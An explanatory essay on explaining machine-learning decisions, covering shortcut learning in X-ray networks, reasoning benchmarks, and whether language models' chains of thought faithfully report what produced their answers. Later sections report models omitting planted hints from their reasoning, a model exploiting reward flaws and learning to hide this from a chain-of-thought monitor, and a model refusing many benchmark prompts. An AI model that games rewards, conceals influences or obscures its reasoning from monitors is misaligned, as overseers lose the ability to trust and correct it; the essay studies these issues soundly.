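Robbins sees a catch-22 when a decision does need an explanation. Someone has to check that the model relied only on acceptable considerations, which requires already knowing what those are. But anyone who knows that, he argues, can write the rules by hand and doesn't need machine learning. He concludes that machine learning should not make decisions that require explanations, such as refusing a loan. Babic and colleagues are sympathetic to his focus on the decision, but they would let a black box refuse the loan if it were reliable and the refusal could be justified.

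They answer the catch-22 by arguing that people can know which considerations should count without knowing how much weight each should get. A law school might agree to judge applicants only on their college grades and admission test scores, and use machine learning to find the combination that picks out the most talented students. The bank did something similar when it chose debt, missed payments and income as inputs and let the training procedure set the weights.

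This is a good answer when the list is short, although a readable formula would usually work too. For an X-ray, nobody can list the acceptable patterns of pixels in advance. But a checker often doesn't need a complete list, although the catch-22 also assumes that she does. Anyone can see that the word "portable" printed on an X-ray is a poor basis for a diagnosis, but only after an explanation has shown that a network is using it.

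### Human minds as black boxes

People trust doctors and judges without being able to look inside their heads. According to the universal inscrutability argument, people should not demand more of machines. Slosser and Olsen (2025) defend a version of this argument against Sarid and Ben-Zvi in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*. Nobody knows in mechanistic detail how either a brain or a language model reaches a legal decision. The law instead requires officials to reconstruct the institution's justifying reasons, whatever their own motives were. Slosser and Olsen think an AI system's lack of motives doesn't matter if it can produce reasons as good as an official's.

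Peters (2024) makes a similar point about science in *Living with Uncertainty*. When scientists classify data themselves, irrelevant features can influence them unconsciously, so there is no guarantee that they use only the relevant ones. Their colleagues can still have rational grounds for trusting them.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi answered that people, unlike neurons, can usually say which considerations moved them. Psychologists have found exceptions. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, and then sometimes used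 a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they had not made, an effect the researchers called choice blindness.

These results show that someone can give a sincere and fluent reason that had nothing to do with the choice. They partly support Slosser and Olsen, but the choices were trivial, and the options were identical or nearly equally good. An official who works through a list of legal criteria and records a finding on each leaves evidence that the shoppers did not. A court can also check whether her later decisions fit the reasons she gave. If officials do often misreport their reasons, that is a reason to check them more carefully rather than to check machines less.

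Slosser and Olsen partly agree, since they regard human fallibility as one of the main reasons the law requires reviewable decisions. Their way of judging an AI system's reasons is harder to accept. They suggest something like a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's answers from a person's. Such a test rewards reasons that sound right, yet they themselves warn against relying on explanations that are persuasive but false.

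### Explanations in terms of beliefs and aims

Requiring an explanation to predict what the system will do in other cases would be a stricter test. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that an explanation that does this is often good enough for judging a decision if it is also short and takes the familiar form of beliefs and aims. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded most of its members, and scans of the members' brains would not help the residents.

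Zerilli bases his account on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. Someone playing against a chess computer can assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, and so expect one of the best few moves without studying its code. Zerilli treats a trained network's learned generalisations as the counterpart of beliefs and its task as the counterpart of an aim, though he doesn't claim that the network literally believes anything. In one experiment, LIME showed that a network was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Zerilli paraphrases this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf. Anyone can see that this is a bad reason, and can predict that the network will mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf.

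His simplified parole example shows that a list of beliefs may not be enough to predict an output. One rule classes prisoners as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence rates above 8 out of 10 for seriousness, and otherwise as low-risk. Another classes prisoners as low-risk if they have behaved well, and otherwise as high-risk. Both rules class a well-behaved 18-year-old whose offence rates 7 as low-risk. If he has behaved badly, the rules disagree, and the list doesn't show which one prevails. Someone predicting the output also has to know the weights.

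Babic and colleagues also cite Dennett, but for the opposite conclusion, that nothing like beliefs and desires can emerge from post-hoc explanations. If Zerilli reads Dennett correctly, whether they can is partly an empirical question, because attributing a belief to a system is legitimate whenever doing so makes the system easier to predict.

Zerilli even accepts an explanation that cites race when a model used only age and criminal history, as long as it predicts the scores, though he calls it somewhat misleading. Such an explanation can fail even if the model stays the same. In the town where a risk score counted only previous arrests, "people in the north are high-risk" would predict the score correctly for 90% of residents. If the people with arrests moved south, that description would no longer predict the score. Zerilli wants a deeper explanation when the short one predicts badly or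 the system malfunctions. He adds that when a model relies on a correlation nobody understands, even a full explanation of the model may not show whether its decision was justified.

### A good reason that played no part

Robbins describes a chess player who picks a move because it makes the board look balanced. The move may happen to be the best one available, and a commentator could then justify it perfectly, but the player's advice about the next move still wouldn't be worth taking.

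A lender's black box could work in the same way. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two districts, and the model refuses everyone from the first and accepts everyone from the second. In the first district 90 of the applicants are heavily in debt, and in the second only 10 are. A reviewer who knew nothing about the districts could justify 90 of the refusals by the applicants' debts and 90 of the approvals by the lack of them. Debt would then justify 180 of the 200 decisions, although the model never used it. If 100 people without debts moved to the first district and applied, the model would refuse them all.

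Babic and colleagues could reply that a reviewer should have spotted the ten unjustified refusals in the first batch. Such review protects applicants if somebody checks every refusal and has the relevant facts. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends the related approach of judging the systems by their outcomes. That would also expose the lender's model, but only after it had turned people away. Neither approach helps much with an output that nobody can review in time, such as a self-driving car's decision to brake.

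Sometimes the justification depends on the model. Suppose the hospital puts Tom low in the queue because he is unlikely to survive the operation. His poor chance of survival would be a good normative reason, but if the hospital's only evidence for it is the model's prediction, the justification is only as reliable as the model.

### Reliable on which cases?

For this reason, Babic and colleagues ask that a model be reliable as well as justifiable. But a model is only ever reliable for a particular range of cases. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

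A single hospital can have the same problem. Suppose dose-AI gets 9,800 of 10,000 doses right, or 98%. It is right for 9,750 of the 9,800 adults and 50 of the 200 children. A doctor treating a child needs to know the figure for children, which is 25%. Testers would discover this if they counted the children separately, but they might instead compare men with women, or one ward with another, and see nothing wrong. A pharmacist who knew that the system calculated every dose as if the patient were an adult would know to check the children's doses before any child received one.

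## Tests of whether models reason or match patterns

A pharmacist who knows how dose-AI calculates can predict which patients it will fail. Researchers who don't know how a model calculates try to tell from its answers whether it follows a procedure that carries over to new cases or matches each case to similar ones in its training data. A model that only matches cases is likely to fail on those that look different from its training data, even if they are no harder.

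Three kinds of test should help to separate these hypotheses:

- Change a detail that has no bearing on the answer. A model that reasons should give the same answer as before.
- Set a problem unlike anything in the training data. A procedure can still work there, but a stored pattern has nothing to match.
- Ask about an intervention in an invented system. Suppose a valve turns on both a lamp and a buzzer, so the records always show them on together. If someone unscrews the lamp, a model that relies only on association would expect the buzzer to stop.

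None of these tests is conclusive. People who reason also make slips, and a pattern-matcher could pass if its training had covered enough variations.

An ordinary test score is weaker evidence, because the test cases usually come from the same source as the training data, and a shortcut (a feature that predicts the right answer in those data but has no proper bearing on it) works on both. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems, which had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two. A trivial model that ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system scored 0.861. Within either system, the trivial model gives everyone the same score and does no better than chance. The network scored 0.805 in one system and 0.733 in the other, so it had learned something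 about pneumonia, but much less than one would infer from the 0.931.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built networks the same way to find out what the networks relied on. They assembled two datasets from public collections.

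| Dataset | Images with COVID-19 | Images without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| I | 408, from scientific publications and websites | 112,120, from one American hospital |
| II | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

Dataset I resembled the data that earlier groups had used. Its positive and negative images came from different places, so any difference between the places, such as the style of lettering on the images, also distinguished the sick from the healthy. Dataset II was meant to be a fairer test.

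The team trained networks on each dataset, then tested them on new images from both. The networks trained on dataset I did very well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images in dataset II. The networks trained on dataset II also did well on new images from their own dataset and badly on images from the other, which surprised the team.

The drop might have come from how the images were selected and labelled. Published X-rays tend to show a disease clearly, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of the Spanish patients may have had nothing visible in their lungs. The team therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained, as it did with simpler models.

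To find the shortcuts, the researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, or the letters that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. To test the letters' effect, the researchers swapped them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold in the healthy patient's image and fell by a factor of nearly 280 in the sick patient's. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these had a larger effect than the letters on the healthy patient's image, and none did on the sick patient's.

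This is strong evidence that the networks used the letters, which are not a reason to diagnose anything. But the networks probably also used some real signs of disease. When the team trained another network to make healthy patients' images look like those of COVID-19 patients, it changed the lungs much as the disease does, along with the letters and borders.

Testing a network at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in images from both datasets. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a stand-in for the disease and still do well at the new hospital. The team therefore thought that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

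Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists. It found no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals.

### School mathematics with altered details

Language models raise the same question, because their training text may contain the test questions or close copies. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and made 50 versions of each, changing the names and numbers but not the steps needed to solve it. They defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, so a model that reasoned should have done equally well on every version.

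Most models did worse on the new versions, though not always by much. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87% on the original questions to an average of 79.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data, but they acknowledge that the drops are not statistically significant under a different test that other researchers prefer. Scores also varied among the 50 sets of questions, but chance could explain much of this. If a model has a 79% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its score will typically vary by about four points between sets, and Gemma2-9B's varied by about three.

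Adding an irrelevant statement had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Two of the models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Accuracy with new names and numbers | Accuracy with an irrelevant statement added |
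|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2024 were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. Subtracting the small kiwis looks like a habit of turning every number into an operation. But school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so some pupils might make the same mistake. One would need pupils' scores on the same questions to know how much of the drop in the models' scores is specific to machines.

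Changes to a problem affect later models much less. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 problems. Of the models it tested, only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the problems included distracting material. The stronger models mostly coped with rewording and unusual formats. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of math problems in 13 ways. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while models with publicly available weights lost considerably more.

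In the same test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but it had refused to answer most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer even if the model could have solved the problem. Typing errors cause a different problem because they can damage information the model needs. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that typing errors cut GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 school problems from 90% to 70%, even though the researchers had told it to work step by step.

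Current models can still be misled about causes. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) planted mistakes in long exchanges about scientific problems, including treating a correlation as a cause. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, lost more than 40 percentage points in one of the four sets of results for this mistake, but fewer than seven in another. This test is closer to Pearl's distinction than the kiwi problem is. But it partly measures whether a model will contradict what is already in the conversation, so a model might understand interventions and still do badly.

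### Puzzles of rising complexity

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A simulator checked each of the models' moves.

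On small puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed almost every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, though they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi made no real difference. The team took these results as signs of fundamental limits on how well the models could generalise.

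*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, made two main objections. The first was that long solutions might not fit within the models' output limits. At about 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks but not with 13. The second was that the models had received a score of zero for failing to solve a river-crossing puzzle that has no solution when six or more pairs of travellers share a boat for three people.

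Shojaee and colleagues later removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. Their main result held, because the models had already started to fail at seven or eight disks and at three pairs. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before reaching their output limits, but suggests that the models cut their answers short to avoid excessive length. That can't explain illegal moves early in a solution, such as those Shojaee and colleagues found about 40 moves into the 255-move puzzle.

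A collapse in the score still doesn't show that a model lacks the right procedure. Suppose a model knows the procedure but makes a mistake on 1% of its moves. If one mistake spoils the solution, its chance of success falls as follows:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A person who understands the puzzle would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves. Such slips could also explain why supplying the procedure didn't help, since a model that already knew it would still make them. The team removed the randomness from one model's word choice, and the model still collapsed, so that randomness was not the main cause. But a model can make slips without it.

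Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. This was only a preliminary test, and the models may have remembered the program, since textbooks often include one. The river crossing is better evidence for pattern-matching. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but failed a river crossing that needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few river crossings in training. Lawsen points out that each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out, whereas other puzzles require a search. Both explanations may be partly right.

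### Results on harder problems in 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a much harder test than school mathematics. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best model scored about 5% on the original 50 problems in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI had corrected or removed faulty problems in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but these changes can't account for most of the rise.

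ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that, on unpublished games, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The higher score reflects both the model and that software, so 62.7% is the fairer comparison with other models.

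These results refute the claim that language models can solve only easy problems or close copies of old ones. They are also strong evidence against Shojaee and colleagues' suggestion that the approach might be running into fundamental barriers. Astra may have practised on similar games or learned techniques that the mathematics problems needed, but people also use practice and learned techniques when they reason.

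These benchmarks don't refute some narrower claims. Neither requires a model to write out a thousand moves without an error, or adds irrelevant details to see whether the answer changes. The games don't test Cummings's argument about self-driving cars, because they have no snow or faulty sensors. A language model's success also has no bearing on whether a hospital's X-ray network relies on lettering.

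### Reasoning in appearance only

A test score would not change some critics' minds. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) focuses on abduction, inferring a plausible cause from an effect. For example, someone who comes home to a wet lawn might infer that it has rained. Inference to the best explanation is a stricter form, in which a person compares several possible causes and accepts the one that best accounts for the evidence.

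A language model asked why a car won't start on a cold morning may mention the battery and the thickened oil, then choose the battery. Floridi and colleagues argue that this only looks like abduction. The model has learned which words tend to follow which from human writing, which is full of explanations, so its output resembles an explanation. It has not checked the battery or anything else. It may produce an explanation even when the right answer is "I don't know", and a false explanation can be as fluent as a true one.

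This is a good argument against accepting an explanation just because it sounds right, but a less convincing argument that no reasoning takes place. A language model does choose its next word from a list of probabilities, but that doesn't show how it calculated them. A program could multiply 17 by 24, give "408" a probability of 99%, and then pick its answer at random according to the probabilities. It would still have multiplied the numbers, even though the last step was random. The experiment in which researchers replaced Texas with California inside Claude also suggests that a model can combine facts before it chooses a word.

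Floridi and colleagues attribute a model's successes to the range of patterns it has learned and its failures to its lack of understanding. This explanation alone could fit any result, but they also predict that a model may fail when someone slightly alters a familiar problem, whereas people can adapt. Many models failed this way in 2024, but the performance of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only slightly, which is evidence against the prediction for the strongest models of 2026.

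Their claim that a language model has no beliefs or intentions is harder to test, and even a perfect score on FrontierMath would not settle it. Without beliefs, a model would have no motivating reasons, however well it solved problems.

### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a reader can sometimes check a model's answer without knowing how the model found it. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or results already proved.

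The sum of two even numbers is even. If a = 2m and b = 2n for whole numbers m and n, then a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number. These steps are a normative reason to accept the claim. They are equally good whether a mathematician, a language model or a random search found them, and a proof checker's kernel can check them without information about their source.

The reviewer who justified the district lender's refusals had no assurance about the next applicant. A proof, however, covers every case in the theorem, so its reader doesn't have to trust the model on new ones. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. Outsiders can check those proofs without access to the model. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians still have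 to examine those themselves.

A checked proof can still mislead if the formal statement doesn't mean what its readers think. Suppose someone mistakenly writes a theorem about numbers that are both greater than 10 and less than 10. There are no such numbers, so Lean will accept a proof of anything about them. A person still has to read the definitions and the statement, which is usually much easier than checking the whole proof.

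A few other fields offer similar checks. Anyone can confirm by multiplication that 8,633 is 89 × 97, however hard the factors were to find. A simulator can check a solution to the Tower of Hanoi, and a simple program can check that a timetable has no clashes. Engineers can prove that software meets a precise specification. Ordinary software tests are weaker because they cover only the cases somebody thought to try.

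No comparable check exists for Steve's loan, because nobody can prove from his file that he will default. A laboratory test can confirm that a patient has COVID-19, but the lettering on her X-ray still isn't a good reason for the diagnosis. Tom's place in the kidney queue depends partly on values, which a proof would have to assume.

A safety-critical system may allow only part of a decision to be checked. An engineer could prove that a car travelling at 20 metres per second will stop within 30 metres once it brakes, if the coefficient of friction between tyres and road is at least 0.7. On ice, where the coefficient might be 0.2, the same formula gives a stopping distance of about 102 metres. The proof is still correct because it assumes the higher friction, but a person or another system has to recognise when the road is icy.

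## Whether a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer

A language model will usually give reasons for an answer when asked. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer. The X-ray networks that relied on lettering could do neither. But a language model produces its reasons the same way it produces its answers, by predicting text, and training on human writing could teach it to give plausible reasons whether or not they describe its own workings. Researchers therefore test whether stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they reflect what produced the answer.

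### Planting a hint

Checking a model's stated reason against the real cause of its answer is difficult because the real cause is usually unknown. Researchers can get around this by introducing a cause themselves.

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice chemistry question. A researcher asks the question again, adding that a Stanford chemistry professor believes the answer is C, which is wrong, and the model answers C. Only the added sentence has changed, so it probably made the difference, as Steve's debt figure did when the engineer replaced it. The researcher then checks whether the chain of thought gives the professor's opinion as a reason for choosing C. If it contains only a chemical argument, it leaves out something that probably changed the answer.

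The usual measure is

disclosure rate = changed answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ÷ all answers changed to match the hint

If a hint changes 40 of 100 answers and the model's explanations acknowledge the hint in 10 of those 40, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. The rate excludes the other 60 answers because the hint did not change them.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they reordered the options in a prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the favoured letter, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the ordering. When the ordering led them to a wrong answer, they wrote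 detailed arguments for it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two newer models trained to reason at length. They planted six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer hidden in data about the question, and computer code that gave away the expected answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

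*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six categories of hint on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The hints pointed to a wrong answer and changed more than 10,000 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Changed answers | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
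| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question mark this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody broke into the answer key and found this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Young suggests that models mention the grader and the stolen answer key more often because their training encourages them to point out ethical violations. The rate also varied between models, from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size was a poor predictor of it.

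### What the disclosure rates measure

The same model can score very differently on different tests. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 39% of the hints in Yanda Chen and colleagues' test, 59% in a test by James Chua and Owain Evans that Barez and colleagues cite, and 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit than Yanda Chen and colleagues', his judge may have used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and DeepSeek may have updated the model between the two tests.

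The measured disclosure rate depends heavily on the judge. Young also scored the answers by searching for telltale words and sending unclear cases to a panel of three language models. By that method, models disclosed the professor's opinion 97.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. The two methods can disagree when a model writes "the professor says C, but let me work it out" and then argues for C on chemical grounds. The word search counts this as disclosure, but Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, so it could reasonably say no.

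Some answers may have changed by accident, leaving the model no influence from the hint to disclose. For the sixth kind of hint, Young moved the target answer to the top of the list without adding any text, and only 186 of 5,976 answers switched to it. If 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row were also accidental, and the model mentioned the hint in none of those, the disclosure rate for the rest would be about 50%. That is still low, but the rate is sensitive to this correction when a hint changes few answers.

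A user who sees only the final answer learns less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but a final answer leaves out most of the working anyway, so the gap alone doesn't show suppression.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

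Hint tests can show that a stated reason is incomplete, but researchers have to examine a model's internal computations to find out whether the steps it describes took place. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers did this for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers asked the model for 36 + 59 without having it write out any steps. They found that it used two parallel paths, rather than a memorised answer or the method children learn at school. One path estimates the sum, using features for adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other works out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The model then combines the two results.

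For example, if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 (an invented range) and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. The model therefore doesn't need to carry a digit from the units to the tens.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, however, it described the school method, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do the arithmetic itself without such guidance. If so, the two skills could have developed separately.

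On one reading, Claude's explanation was false. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described a procedure they had not found. A bank that asked a language model how it had assessed Steve's file would have little reason to expect a more accurate account.

On a more charitable reading, Claude explained why 95 is correct rather than how it reached that answer. The school method proves that 36 + 59 is 95, and anyone can check it. The method is therefore a normative reason to accept the answer, although it did not cause Claude to give it. This is enough for someone who only wants to know whether 95 is right.

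The first reading better fits the question the researchers asked. Their tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so they could have missed some carrying, but the paths they found already differ from Claude's description. The result is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because Claude described its method after answering. If it had written "carry the 1" first, those words would have been part of the text from which it produced the answer.

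The same researchers also found that the faithfulness of Claude's written working varied with the problem. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, they found features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which they found no trace. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

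### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can't be treated as an explanation of a model's answer without further checks. In their view, an explanation is faithful only if its reasoning is correct, it contains steps that the answer depends on, and it includes every influence that matters. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret models, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

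Part of the evidence comes from mistakes that a model corrects without saying so. In one example, a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. It writes that the longest side is 16, but later uses the correct length, 13, and gets the right perimeter, 30. Following its written steps would have given 33, so the 13 must have come from some other calculation.

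*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for similar failures on standard questions, without planting hints. One warning sign is a model giving the same answer to contradictory questions. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then say yes to the reverse, with a different argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the model may have been inclined to say yes. Models trained to reason at length generally did better in this study but were not entirely faithful.

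Barez and colleagues think a model's stated reasons are likely to differ from what produced its answer because a language model does many calculations at once, whereas a chain of thought has to present them in sequence. The written steps may also improve answers for reasons unrelated to their meaning. In some experiments, models solved more problems when researchers added meaningless filler such as dots, which lets a model do more computation before answering.

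Another test deletes or alters a written step to see whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12", and they infer that the model wasn't relying on the step. This doesn't follow, because they also report that when researchers block one route through a network, another can take over. The model may have relied on the step when it was present and reached the answer another way once it was deleted. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports a broader objection, that tests of this kind measure the consistency of a model's outputs, not how it works inside.

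In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. A doctor might say that she diagnosed flu from a patient's fever and cough, without mentioning that half the town has flu. She has left out an influence, but the symptoms she named may have influenced her too. On questions that need several steps, they found that chains of thought that failed the hint test were often faithful by other measures. For some models, this was true of more than half of them.

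This is a good reason not to call every omission a fabrication. It is less reassuring to someone who reads the reasoning to check whether something improper influenced the model. If the model relied on a stolen answer key, that reader needs to know about it, even if the rest of the reasoning is accurate.

### Problems that need written steps

Following a professor's hint takes no written working, since the model only has to repeat a letter. Harder problems may be different. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, points out that a person who knows the multiplication table can still work out 743 × 862 with pencil and paper. The person might write

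743 × 800 = 594,400
743 × 60 = 44,580
743 × 2 = 1,486

and add these to get 640,466. If someone secretly changed 44,580 to 44,680 before the addition, the total would come out as 640,566. The written numbers are therefore part of what produces the answer, unless the person can also do the whole sum mentally.

Some researchers think a chain of thought can work in this way when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without it. Barez and colleagues agree that this is possible, since models often fail at complex reasoning without written steps, but they say direct evidence is limited and recommend judging faithfulness task by task. Even steps that affect the answer can leave out other influences. For example, a model could do every line of a multiplication correctly but have chosen which numbers to multiply because of an unstated hint.

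The best evidence that chains of thought are useful comes from monitoring them for misbehaviour. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that chains of thought could reveal when a model was exploiting flaws in its task to earn rewards. But when they used the same monitoring to decide the model's rewards, the model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still exploiting the flaws.

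Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well someone can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. Monitorability doesn't require complete faithfulness, because a chain of thought that omits most of the computation may still mention a plan to cheat. Describing every calculation accurately doesn't guarantee monitorability either, since the description may leave out a fact that the monitor needs.

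A model's reasoning can also be less monitorable than its predecessor's, as OpenAI reported of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Results from earlier models, including the 12 that Young tested, therefore can't show how much a reader would learn from Astra's reasoning.

### Judging an explanation by its content

Choi thinks critics of language models ask for the wrong kind of explanation. People who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that would, if true, make sense of the answer, not a record of the speaker's neurons, which the speaker couldn't give them anyway. A language model can supply such reasons. Choi would judge them by whether they are correct about the subject, without requiring the model to trace its own activations.

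In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) makes a similar proposal for models that make moral decisions, such as one driving a public bus. He assumes that these models have no moral understanding, and would assess the reasons they give as public justifications, a standard he calls "sound confabulation". He also warns that people could trust a model too much if they mistake these reasons for its actual reasoning.

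Judging an argument by its content works well for arithmetic and proofs, where a reader can check every step. In the chemistry example, an expert could find the flaw in the model's argument for C without knowing about the professor, but a student who asked because she didn't know the answer might well be convinced. She also couldn't tell from the argument's content whether the model would have argued just as fluently for B, as it did before the hint.

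Choi's comparison with people leaves out a kind of question between these two, such as whether the professor's opinion swayed the answer. Answering it doesn't require describing neurons or activations. People can often answer such questions, although the shoppers who chose between identical stockings could not. The hint test checks whether a model answers such questions truthfully, and in Young's results the models often did not volunteer a true answer.

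### What a stated reason is evidence for

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model, which refuses Steve a loan and writes that his debts are too high. The bank can test this possible justification by checking whether his debts are high and whether borrowers with similar debts usually default. If both are true, the bank has a normative reason to refuse him, regardless of how the model produced its answer.

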